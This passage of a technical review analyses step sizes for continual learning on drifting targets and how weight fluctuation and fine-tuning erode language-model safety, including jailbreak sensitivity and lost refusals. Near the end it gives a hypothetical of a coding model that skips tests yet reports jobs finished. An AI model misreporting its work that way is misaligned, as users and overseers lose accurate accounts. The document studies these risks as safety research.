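With steady movement (q = 0), the average error no longer vanishes. Its long-run value m satisfies m = (1 − η)m − δ, so m = −δ/η. The model trails by δ/η, and the noise adds its usual spread around that point:

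average squared error = ηr/(2 − η) + (δ/η)²

The table gives both errors for r = 1. The wandering target moves by a typical 0.01 per update in a random direction, while the steady target moves by exactly 0.01, always in the same direction.

| Step size η | Error, wandering target | Error, steady target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 0.07 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

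The wandering target's lowest error is 0.010, at a step of about 0.01. The steady target's is 0.057, at a step of about 0.07.

A target that moves steadily in one direction is harder to follow than one that wanders at random, because random moves partly cancel. After n updates, a wandering target is typically 0.01 × √n from where it began, while a steady one has moved 0.01 × n. Over a year of 1,750 updates, those distances are 0.42 and 17.5. The steady target also moves further within the model's memory. At η = 0.01, the readings that make up the weight are on average 100 updates old, and in that time the steady target has moved by 1 and the wandering target by about 0.1.

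If a developer mistakes one kind of movement for the other, the error grows much more when the step is too small than when it is too large. A step of 0.01 on a steadily moving target makes the error about eighteen times its minimum, while a step of 0.07 on a wandering target makes it nearly four times its minimum. The larger step is therefore safer if the developer cannot tell which kind of movement to expect.

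In the reply-length example, the target wanders by about a word per update (q = 1) and also grows by a tenth of a word per update (δ = 0.1). The noise variance is 400. With both effects, the best step is about 0.06, which gives a typical distance from the target of 4.9 words. The step of 0.1 used so far gives 5.2 words, compared with 4.6 for a fixed target, and a step of 0.01 gives 12. The error changes little near its minimum, so a rough estimate of the best step is enough.

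### Why no other method beats it on a wandering target

In the scalar model with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and movement, no rule, however elaborate, can follow a wandering target better than a constant step.

The proof uses the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy readings. The filter carries along the variance P of its uncertainty about the target. A new reading moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards it, where

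K = P / (P + r)

An uncertain filter therefore trusts the reading more. The reading reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the target's next movement adds q. In the long run the loss and the gain balance:

P = (1 − K) P + q, so KP = q

Replacing P by Kr/(1 − K), which is the formula for K rearranged, gives

K² r + K q − q = 0

The best constant step size is where the derivative of V with respect to η is zero. This condition simplifies to η²r + ηq − q = 0, the same equation that gives the steady-state Kalman gain. With this step size, the ordinary update is the steady-state Kalman filter, and the two errors are equal, with V = P = ηr/(1 − η).

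If the noise and the target's movement are both Gaussian, the Kalman estimate is the target's expected value given every reading so far, and no other estimate from the same readings has a lower average squared error. This is a theorem about the scalar model, so no rule using these readings can get below the error of 0.010 for these values of r and q. If the movement is not Gaussian, the constant step is still the best linear rule, but a non-linear rule may do better. For example, if the target mostly stands still and occasionally jumps, a rule could ignore small prediction errors and respond strongly to large ones.

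In a test on a real communication channel, *A Probabilistic Least-Mean-Squares Filter* (2015) compared several ways of setting the step size, including one that adjusts it according to the filter's uncertainty. That method and a constant step size tracked the channel best when each used its best settings.

For small steps, the irreducible error is close to √(qr). A developer needs four times as many independent reactions per batch to halve it. Shorter cycles do not help, because halving the cycle halves q, the movement per update, but also halves the batch, which doubles r. Information from outside the feedback can help. For example, a developer can learn where the target is going from release notes that announce a change to a software library, before any user complains.

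### The bound for many weights

Engineers know the constant-step rule as the least-mean-squares filter. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) rederives its error for a wandering target with any number of weights. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, cover a much wider class of error surfaces and almost any kind of movement. They prove that with a constant step

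E‖θₜ − θ*ₜ‖² ≤ C × [ (1 − μη)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*₀‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))² ]

Here ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights, C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and μ is the smallest curvature of the error surface in any direction. The noise in each correction has variance at most σ², and the target's average squared movement per update is at most Δ². The scalar model has μ = 1, σ² = r and, for a steady target, Δ = δ.

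The optimisation term is what remains of the starting error, and it fades exponentially. The noise term rises with the step size and the drift term falls with it, and neither fades with time. Together they are smallest at

η* = (2Δ² / (μσ²))^(1/3)

Because of this cube root, a target that moves eight times as fast needs a step four times as large, and the remaining error is also four times as large. In the scalar example, the formula gives a step of 0.058, close to the exact optimum of 0.072 for steady movement. It is far from the 0.01 that suits a wandering target, because the bound has to hold for every kind of movement of the given size, including steady movement.

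The formula applies only while η* is at most 1/(2L), where L is the largest curvature of the surface, because the theorem does not cover larger steps. If Δ/σ is below √(μ/(16L³)), the target moves slowly relative to the noise, and the cube-root step is best. Above that threshold, the target moves fast enough that noise no longer affects the choice, and the best step is about as large as it would be with perfect feedback. In the scalar model the threshold is 1/4. The reply-length example is well below it, since the target moves by about one word and the noise is 20 words.

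It is unclear which regime a real language model is in. Jackson and colleagues remark that live feedback is noisy and needs large batches, which suggests that the target moves slowly relative to the noise. But a network's error surface is nearly flat in some directions, and a small μ lowers the threshold.

The bound is an average over many hypothetical runs, but a deployment happens only once, so Cutler and colleagues also prove a version for a single run. If the noise and the target's movement both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, the error at a given time stays within a similar bound with probability 1 − p, with an extra factor that grows with log(1/p).

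### Start with large steps, then hold

η* is the right step size to finish with, but using it from the start reduces the initial error slowly. To speed this up, Cutler and colleagues start with the largest allowed step and hold it until most of the initial error is gone. They then move the step to the midpoint between its current value and η*, hold it again, and repeat. The step approaches η*, which they call the critical step size, and goes no lower.

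In the reply-length example, suppose the model starts 50 words from the target and the critical step is 0.06. A constant step of 0.06 takes 63 updates to reduce the typical distance to 5.3 words. A schedule with steps of 0.5 for seven updates, 0.28 for three, 0.17 for five, 0.115 for seven and 0.0875 for six reaches the same distance in 28 updates. At five hours per update, the schedule takes six days instead of thirteen.

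In the theorem, the time needed with a constant step is roughly σ²/(μ²E) times the logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to E, the lowest error the bound allows. With the schedule, the time is roughly L/μ times the same logarithm, plus σ²/(μ²E). This is shorter when the noise is large, because L/μ is then smaller than σ²/(μ²E).

A developer would not release checkpoints from the early part of such a schedule, because at a step of 0.5 one unlucky batch can move the model halfway to a wrong reading. The large steps belong in training before release. Once users depend on the model, the schedule has little further benefit unless the target jumps.

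### One jump or many small moves

Cutler and colleagues describe movement by a single limit, Δ, which treats a year with one upheaval like a year of constant upheaval. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, instead adds up the squared movements over the whole run. Call the sum W. The theorem covers corrections that are linear in the weights, of which the scalar model is a special case. There the total squared error over T updates is at most

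(θ₁ − θ*₁)²/η + ηrT/(2 − η) + W/η²

Suppose the target moves by 10 in total over 1,000 updates. In steps of 0.01, W is 0.1, but in a single jump it is 100. The jump is much more costly, even with the best constant step for each case. By exact calculation, an early jump leaves an average squared error of 0.37 per update, compared with 0.057 for the gradual movement. The best step for the jump is also much larger, at 0.27. (Consistent movement costs more than random movement when both have the same size per update. This comparison instead fixes the total distance.)

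Khodadadian also proves a lower bound. With Gaussian noise and a moderate W, every method has a total error of at least a constant times (rT)^(2/3) W^(1/3) on some target sequence, even if it sees all the readings before making any estimate. A well-chosen constant step achieves the same scaling without seeing future readings. But the constant factor is 1/4096 in the lower bound and 2 in the upper bound, so the theorem shows how the unavoidable error grows with noise and movement but bounds its size only loosely.

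Correlated noise makes tracking harder too. If the errors in successive batches have a correlation of 0.5, the bound rises by a factor of about 2.1, and Khodadadian shows that for some targets this growth is unavoidable. These results all assume that the developer knows the noise and the movement well enough to choose the step, although some methods estimate the step during the run.

### Momentum and lag

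A developer could in principle avoid lagging behind a target that moves perfectly steadily. If they knew δ, adding it to every update would cancel the lag, and shrinking steps would work again. This is consistent with Khodadadian's lower bound, which concerns the hardest target sequences, because a target known to move steadily is easy to follow.

Momentum, a common addition to the gradient update, looks as if it should have this effect. It carries a fraction m of each move over into the next:

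vₜ₊₁ = m vₜ + γ(yₜ − θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

Here γ is the step size and m is often 0.9. When the model keeps pace with a steady target, each move v equals δ on average, so δ = mδ + γ × lag, and

lag = (1 − m) δ / γ

The apparent tenfold improvement at m = 0.9 arises because momentum repeats each correction in later updates, until its total effect is 1/(1 − m) = 10 times as large. In a fair comparison, γ is a tenth of η, so the lag is again δ/η, and the noise floor is almost the same too. When the target moves steadily, momentum in the scalar model therefore does little more than change the effective step size.

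Momentum slows the response to a sudden change in the target. The first plain update after the change, with η = 0.072, closes 7% of the gap, while the first momentum update, with γ = 0.0072, closes only 0.7% because most of its move still comes from earlier corrections. Halving the gap takes 10 updates without momentum and 16 with it.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove bounds for the same class of surfaces as Cutler and colleagues. In their bound, momentum multiplies the starting-error term by 1/(1 − m)² and, at the same γ, the noise term by 1/(1 − m). The bound also requires γ to be at most μ(1 − m)²/(4L²), which at m = 0.9 is a hundred times lower than without momentum. In the scalar model this cap is 0.0025. At that γ, the lag is 0.4 and the total squared error is 0.17, three times that of the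 best plain update.

The paper also gives a lower bound, based on targets that shift suddenly and then hold still. After each shift, momentum with a constant step needs a number of updates proportional to (L/μ)/(1 − m) to recover, where L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures and m is the momentum coefficient. This recovery period is called the "inertia window". If L is 100 times μ and m = 0.9, it lasts on the order of 1,000 updates, or roughly seven months at one update every five hours.

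This result covers only momentum with steps below a cap of the same kind, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the scalar model, momentum is stable for any γ up to 2(1 + m), which is 3.8 at m = 0.9. A developer could therefore choose 0.0072 and avoid most of the penalty on a steady target, though not the slow start after a jump. Developers may have less freedom on uneven surfaces.

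The experiments agree with the theory. On simulated problems that included a small neural network, Sahu and colleagues found that momentum tracked worse as the target moved faster, as m increased and as the curvature became more uneven, while the plain update was less affected. Momentum can still help when the target hardly moves, because it lowers the noise floor at the largest step their theorem allows, though it also slows convergence. They also suggest resetting v to zero whenever new corrections keep pointing against it, but have not proved that this works. Adam also averages past corrections, but these theorems do not cover its rescaled steps.

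### Which assumptions a language model breaks

Cutler and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues assume strong convexity, which means the error surface curves upwards by at least μ in every direction and so has exactly one lowest point. A large network violates this assumption because many different settings of its weights produce the same outputs, so there is no single θ* to be near. Sahu and colleagues expect their proof method to extend to weaker conditions, such as a surface that is strongly convex only near the model's current weights, but they have not worked this out.

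Nearly flat directions are also a practical problem. At a step of 0.07, a steady movement of 0.01 per update produces a lag of 0.14 in a direction with curvature 1, and a lag of 14 in a direction with curvature 0.01. The same lag causes less loss in a flatter direction, but the loss there is still a hundred times greater. By the cube-root formula, the flatter direction would need a step almost five times as large. A single step size for the whole network is therefore a compromise, and optimisers such as Adam only partly improve on it.

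Bounded drift is easier to accept, since no single change in users' tasks or in the facts is infinitely large. But the bound Δ has to cover future changes. A new programming framework or millions of new users could move the target further than anything in the data the developer used to choose the step size.

The bounds also require corrections to be right on average, and users' systematic errors violate this requirement. The scalar formulas also assume that the target moves independently of the model, but people may change what they ask for in response to the model's answers.

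Finally, the scalar model assumes that each reading reflects the current target, but real feedback arrives late. A delay of d updates adds dδ to the lag. For Composer the effect is still small, because most interactions are short and, according to Jackson and colleagues, feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. If feedback took a day, the target would move for about five more updates before the model could respond. In the steady example, this would increase the lag from 0.14 to 0.19.

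## How fluctuating weights become misbehaviour

Tracking error is a distance between two sets of weights, but users see only the model's replies. Some errors in the weights have no effect that a user would notice, while others make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. Estimating misbehaviour therefore requires a rule that links weights to behaviour.

### Samples, checkpoints and users

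A model's behaviour would vary even if its developer stopped updating it. One source is sampling variation: the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same checkpoint may refuse a request once and comply when the user repeats it. Another is user variation, because people ask for different things. A checkpoint that almost never misbehaves with programmers may often do so with people who want medical advice. Continual updating adds behavioural variance, meaning that behaviour on the same inputs changes from one checkpoint to the next.

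A careless test can confuse the three. Suppose half the checkpoints give a bad reply to 0.5% of a fixed set of prompts and the other half to 1.5%. The behavioural variance then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the developer runs 1,000 prompts on each checkpoint, sampling adds an error of about 0.3 points, and the difference between checkpoints is visible on average. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is about 1 point, which hides the difference. If the developer takes each checkpoint's prompts from that day's traffic, a change in what users ask will look like a change in the model.

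*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured sampling variation by asking each of 40 model configurations the same 180 questions twice. The questions tested whether a model would seek resources or influence that its task did not need. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about three points between two runs of an unchanged model. Mistakes by the model that graded the answers explained only 2–16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, so adding questions would help much more than improving the grader.

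Some change between checkpoints is desirable because the target moves. Irreducible behavioural variance is the variation around the conduct wanted at the time that remains at the best step size. If a small change in the scalar model's weight changes some measure of conduct by b per unit, this variance is about b²V, where V is the weight's average squared error. In the earlier example of a wandering target (r = 1, q = 0.0001), V cannot fall below 0.010 if the noise and movement are Gaussian. For a large network, irreducible variance can be defined but not calculated, because nobody knows the best step size or the slope b.

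### When conduct fails past a threshold

Under the simplest rule, the model misbehaves only when its weight is more than 0.3 above the target. If the noise and movement are Gaussian, the weight's error follows a normal distribution with variance V, and the share of checkpoints that misbehave is the probability that this error exceeds 0.3.

| Step size η | Typical distance from target | Checkpoints out of bounds | Number in a year of 1,750 | Average length of a bad spell |
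|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 9.1% | 159 | 31 updates |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14% | 2 | 5 updates |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 9.7% | 169 | 3 updates |

The best step size more than halves the weight's typical distance from its target, and it cuts failures by a factor of almost seventy because the tail of a bell curve shrinks much faster than its width. The largest and smallest step sizes fail about equally often, but for different reasons. At a step size of 0.1, the weight follows the noise, and a bad spell lasts about 16 hours with one update every five hours. At 0.001, the weight cannot keep up with the target, and a bad spell lasts almost a week.

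The share of bad checkpoints is just as sensitive to the threshold. At η = 0.01, moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the share from 0.14% to 2.3%, and moving it to 0.4 lowers the share to 0.003%. Widening the margin between wanted and unacceptable conduct may therefore help a developer more than fine-tuning the step size.

Experiments on real networks give this rule some support. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with seven or eight billion weights by changing their weights at random. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety hardly moved until the changes reached a certain size, and then they collapsed. The paper calls the region where scores hold steady a basin. In the Llama and Qwen models the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic language ability, but in Mistral it was much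 narrower. In the most damaging direction the researchers could find, even a tiny change destroyed every ability. The threshold is therefore far away in most directions but very close in a few. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights in directions between these extremes.

A model's responses are less stable for prompts near the edge of what it will refuse. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that small random changes to Llama-2's weights had a large effect on whether jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) worked, and that some of the altered models were much safer than the original. However, the paper had only six jailbreak prompts available for Llama-2, and four of them worked on the unaltered model.

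### Why fluctuation makes rare conduct more common

The basins partly reflect how benchmarks score answers. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they measured the answer's probability. The smooth landscape matters more for rare misbehaviour. If the probability of a dangerous reply rises from 1 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000, few benchmarks will detect the change, but a service that handles a million such requests will give 600 more dangerous replies.

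A natural way to describe gradual change is through log-odds. If p is the probability of a bad reply, then

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose the typical checkpoint has a small probability p₀, and that fluctuation in the weights makes the log-odds vary from checkpoint to checkpoint along a bell curve with standard deviation s. When p is small, adding x to the log-odds multiplies p by about eˣ. The average over all checkpoints is then

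average rate ≈ p₀ × exp(s²/2)

The average exceeds p₀ because an increase in the log-odds raises the rate more than an equal decrease lowers it. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the rate by 7.4 and subtracting 2 divides it by 7.4, so the mean of the two rates is 3.8 times p₀. With fluctuation, the average rate is 1.65 times p₀ for s = 1 and about 7 times p₀ for s = 2.

The extra failures come from a minority of checkpoints. At s = 2, the worst 5% of checkpoints produce more than 60% of the bad replies, while the median checkpoint still misbehaves at rate p₀. A developer who thoroughly tests one typical checkpoint would find 1 bad reply in 10,000, but users receive 7 in 10,000 over the year.

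A larger step size increases s. If the log-odds change by 10 per unit of weight, s is 1 at the best step size of 0.01 and 2.3 at a step size of 0.1. With p₀ at 1 in 10,000, this increase in s raises the multiplier from 1.65 to about 13.

Common behaviour does not show this effect. When a behaviour occurs about 50% of the time, the effects of increases and decreases in its log-odds cancel almost exactly, so fluctuation changes how often it occurs on a given day but not on average.

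The direction of the effect depends on the curve that links weights to conduct, but its scaling with the step size η is known for some problems. For smooth bowl-shaped loss surfaces and a fixed target, Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that, for small η, the long-run average of any sufficiently smooth function of the weights differs from its value at the target by an amount proportional to η. The probability of a bad reply is such a function, so halving a small step should roughly halve the excess. Applying this result to a language model is an extrapolation, and no one has published a measurement of s for a model that learns from live users.

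### Directions without a pull

With many weights, the fluctuation can be small in one direction and large in another. Three matrices describe it. H is the curvature of the loss, which sets how strongly feedback pulls the weights back in each direction. C is the covariance of the noise in a single correction. Σ is the covariance of the weights around the target after many updates. For small steps,

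HΣ + ΣH = ηC

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) obtains this equation by treating many small updates as continuous motion in a bowl, with noise that is about the same everywhere near the bottom. Along a single direction with curvature h and noise variance c, it reduces to

variance = ηc / (2h)

With h = 1 and c = r, this is the small-step noise floor of the scalar model. With h = 0.01, the variance is a hundred times larger. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the continuous approximation fails at large step sizes. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a rigorous version, provided the feedback pulls the weights back in every direction. The proof covers small fluctuations around an optimum and does not establish a long-run distribution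 for a full non-linear model.

If feedback exerts no pull in some direction, h is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Each update adds noise with variance η²c and nothing removes it, so after t updates

variance = η²ct

This is a random walk, and it never levels off. The table shows such a direction with c = 1 and η = 0.01. The same step size kept 99.86% of checkpoints within bounds when feedback did pull the weights back.

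| Updates | Time at one update every five hours | Typical distance from the start | Chance of being more than 0.3 to the bad side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 weeks | 0.10 | 0.13% |
| 430 | 3 months | 0.21 | 7% |
| 1,750 | 1 year | 0.42 | 24% |
| 8,750 | 5 years | 0.94 | 37% |

A three-week test would find nothing wrong. A very weak pull hardly helps on these timescales either, because with h = 0.001 the variance takes on the order of 50,000 updates, or 29 years, to level off. Some developers add an artificial pull called an anchor, which penalizes moving away from a reference model.

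Weights wander only in directions where updates are noisy but have no average pull, and reinforcement learning can produce such directions. An update reinforces whatever well-rewarded replies share, including incidental features. Suppose users do not care whether a reply begins with "Sure". Replies that begin with it may happen to score slightly better in one batch and slightly worse in the next. The average pull on the opening word is zero, but noise still shifts the model's habit with each update, so the habit wanders.

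A change in a reply's opening words would be harmless in a recipe but perhaps not in a response to a dangerous request. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples for only ten updates, it learned to begin with "Sure, here is" and refused far less often, but kept its other skills. Few ordinary users send requests that would expose such a change, so their feedback would hardly correct it. Refusals of rare, dangerous requests could therefore plausibly drift unchecked, though nobody has demonstrated this in a deployed model.

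The equation also allows a less dangerous case, in which the noise in each direction is proportional to the pull. The variance is then the same in every direction with a pull, and the weights do not move in directions without one. The danger therefore depends on how much noise reaches the directions that feedback does not constrain.

### Do real networks wander?

A network's weights keep changing after its performance has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five trained image-recognition networks and resumed training them. The squared distance from the weights at which training resumed kept growing as a power of the number of updates (the power is 1 for a random walk).

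*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared this movement with changes in output in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Between updates 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between weights grew as the number of updates raised to a power of 0.83 to 1.1, close to a random walk. The squared change in the probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 texts grew with a power of only 0.15 to 0.33. Ten times as many updates thus increased the squared distance between weights roughly tenfold, but increased the squared change in output by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1, probably because many different settings of the weights produce the same output.

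This finding is less reassuring for rare refusals than for ordinary text, because the 10,000 texts came from Pythia's training corpus, so training was constantly correcting the outputs that Kishino and colleagues measured. The power for the outputs was also highest in the largest model.

In other models, the weights moved less freely. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) examined one layer of OpenCoder, a programming model trained with a constant step size. Over 1,000 updates, its weights moved 51–67% as far as they would have in a free random walk. Over 20,000 to 30,000 updates, they moved 65% as far early in training and 30% as far late in training, so successive updates cancelled each other more as training went on. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also found that when finished language models continued training on their original data, their weights spread more slowly than in a random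 walk.

Step size strongly affects how far the weights move. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a diffusion model's weights moved by about 68 units per 1,000 updates late in training at a constant step size. After a schedule that shrank the steps, the weights moved by 0.85 units, or eighty times less. Some of the movement at the constant step size may have been useful learning rather than noise.

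The clearest random walk in a language model comes from an unusual training method called an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to all of a model's weights, tests the altered copies and moves the original towards the more successful ones. This adds noise in every direction, including those that don't affect performance on the task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used this method to train a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates for each. The distance from the original weights was 87 after the first task, then 123, 150 and 173. A pure random walk that had moved 87 after the first task would have reached 174 after the fourth. Their formula for the squared distance is the η²ct law summed over all the weights, and it predicts the first distance to within about 1%.

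Hoy and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. GRPO reached similar accuracy, but the weights had moved only 1.84 by the end. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge not used in training, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of instruction-following, however, the score rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 under GRPO. A model's weights can evidently move a long way with modest effects on its behaviour. Developers who train on user feedback with reinforcement learning are closer to the GRPO case, in which the weights moved very little.

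### Why chance alone may do little harm

A theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to rule out random wandering of the weights as a serious threat to safety. Suppose that safety depends on d of the n directions in weight space, and that an update of fixed length points in a random direction. On average, a fraction d/n of the update's squared length lies in those d directions. If 1,000 directions matter in a model with eight billion weights, that fraction is one in eight million.

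However, the theorem holds the total length of the update constant. If a random walk has the same noise in every direction, its total squared length grows with n. This growth cancels the dilution, so each sensitive direction still receives a variance of η²ct. A model's size therefore protects it only if the noise per direction is small.

Springer and colleagues conclude that the erosion of safety seen in practice has a systematic cause. They argue that training on a harmless task may at first move the weights at right angles to the directions that safety is sensitive to, but the curvature of the task's loss then bends the path towards those directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows at least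 as fast as the fourth power of training time.

The experiments support parts of this account. All seven training sets, including the harmless ones, made two small models more harmful. When all the weights were trained, the overlap between the weight changes and the safety directions mostly distinguished the damaging sets from the others. It did not do so for LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Measuring the bending would have taken too much compute, so the fourth-power law has been proved for idealised training but not tested in these experiments.

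### Safety erosion under repeated fine-tuning

Repeated fine-tuning can test whether safety erodes randomly or systematically. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, summaries of German news and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They tried all six orders and asked each resulting model 240 harmful questions. On average, the share of these questions answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B.

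Mistral became more dangerous in all six task orders. Because it started near 50%, random fluctuation in the log-odds alone should have made it safer about as often as more dangerous. Both models also refused far fewer harmless questions that sounded dangerous, with Llama's refusal rate falling from 72% to 12%. Both changes are towards compliance. A simple explanation is that the three tasks contain only requests that should be answered, so the training rewards answering and never refusing. Feedback from ordinary users also comes mostly from such requests.

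The rates still changed irregularly from task to task. In one order, Mistral's rate rose to 72.9% after two tasks and fell to 57.9% after the third. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last. Repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that erosion, rather than fluctuation, caused most of the damage. Llama's average shift over the three tasks was about 2.1 in log-odds. The standard deviation was about 0.55 between orders and about 0.1 between seeds. By the formula for rare conduct, a spread of 0.55 raises an average rate by only 17%, whereas a shift of 2.1 multiplies the odds by eight.

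In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found an even steeper decline over a longer sequence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 after each successive subject. Five runs with different seeds differed by only about two points. Unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, they found that the order of subjects made little difference. After the first three subjects, the score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in every order. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar damage after fine-tuning on a single harmless task and treats it as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

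None of these results shows how quickly safety would erode in a model like Composer. Each stage of the experiments trains on thousands of examples of one new task, while a live update mixes many tasks that the model already performs. A release check can also reject a checkpoint that no longer refuses harmful requests. The experiments do show that a model can become less safe without any harmful training data, and that the loss accumulates if nothing counteracts it.

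The loss may be easier to reverse than it looks. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of text-classification tasks and then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into an answer. After plain sequential fine-tuning, this closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap with a model trained on all the tasks together. Much of the earlier knowledge was still present, but the final layer no longer used it correctly. The study did not test safety, so it is an open question whether refusals survive in the same way.

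A safety test can also miss a change in the weights. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its share of acceptable answers to the questions about self-interest was 1.2 points lower, within the margin of error. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A company that shortened its model's reasoning to save money could expose damage that had built up unnoticed.

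### Changes between versions of deployed models

Outside researchers have often seen deployed models change. In the comparison that opens Kaplan's review, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to Kaplan, no study of this kind reports the smallest change it could have detected.

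*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same political questions twice a day. After 25 days, the scores from four of the model configurations differed from their earlier scores by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 points between different models on the same day. The 25-day differences include ordinary variation between runs, so the real drift is smaller. Political news may also have affected the answers, since the measurements took place just before the US midterm elections.

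The change can be abrupt. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o's judgements influenced the preferences of an AI agent that adapted to them. This influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the dated model name and the procedure were the same. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but a change in the format of the replies could also have broken the measurement and produced a zero in every run.

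A change in a model's behaviour does not prove that its weights have changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates "version drift", in which a provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a likely case of version drift. Although the researchers had requested a fixed version of a hosted model, one component of its bias halved while another stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers, but in the closest configuration they could restore later, it reasoned before every answer.

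Nobody has published a measurement of the noise floor of a deployed language model. Comparing two versions is not enough, because any difference could come from random fluctuation, deliberate changes or a shift in the training target. The developer would have to run the same prompts on a long series of successive checkpoints and subtract the sampling variance from the variance between checkpoints. If misbehaviour occurs in 1% of replies and the true rate varies by 0.2 percentage points, 10,000 prompts per checkpoint would reduce the sampling error to 0.1 points, and a hundred checkpoints would require a million replies. For misbehaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies, the same relative precision would require a hundred million replies.

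## Rare large departures from good behaviour

In the scalar model, feedback always pulls the weight back towards one target, but a real model may settle into any of several behaviours. Suppose a coding model can either run the tests before reporting that a job is finished, or skip them and report success, and users keep the code about equally often in both cases. A halfway habit of running the tests but ignoring the results takes as long as testing properly and is as unreliable as not testing. Feedback therefore pushes the model away from the halfway habit and towards whichever of the other two is nearer.

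The loss surface in this example has two valleys with a hill between them. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of weights from which error-free updates would lead down to its lowest point. (Chen and colleagues used "basin" to mean the region where benchmark scores hold steady.) While the model stays in one basin, noise makes its behaviour vary around one habit. If noise carries the model over the hill, feedback keeps it in the new habit instead of correcting the change. Qian and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, argue that once an algorithm is close to a stable point, its probability of escape is a better measure of stability than the bell curve around that point.

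### Why every basin has an exit

With a constant step size and noise that has no upper limit, the model eventually leaves any basin. Berglund (2011) sketches the proof in *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics. If we divide the run into stretches of, say, 100 updates, the errors in each stretch have some small probability p of pushing far enough in one direction to carry the model out. The chance that it is still inside after k stretches is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

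The theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events, shows how small p is. It assigns each path out of the basin a cost, which measures how much the noise has to work against the pull of the feedback. The probability of following a path is roughly exp(−cost/η). On the cheapest way out, the noise at each point cancels the pull and then pushes equally hard the other way. If the noise is Gaussian with variance r and the barrier (the height of the hill above the valley) is Δf, the cheapest path costs 2Δf/r. The average wait is therefore roughly

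exp( 2Δf / (ηr) )

updates, multiplied by a factor that changes much more slowly. The wait grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the step size.

### The double well

The standard example is

f(x) = (x² − 1)² / 4

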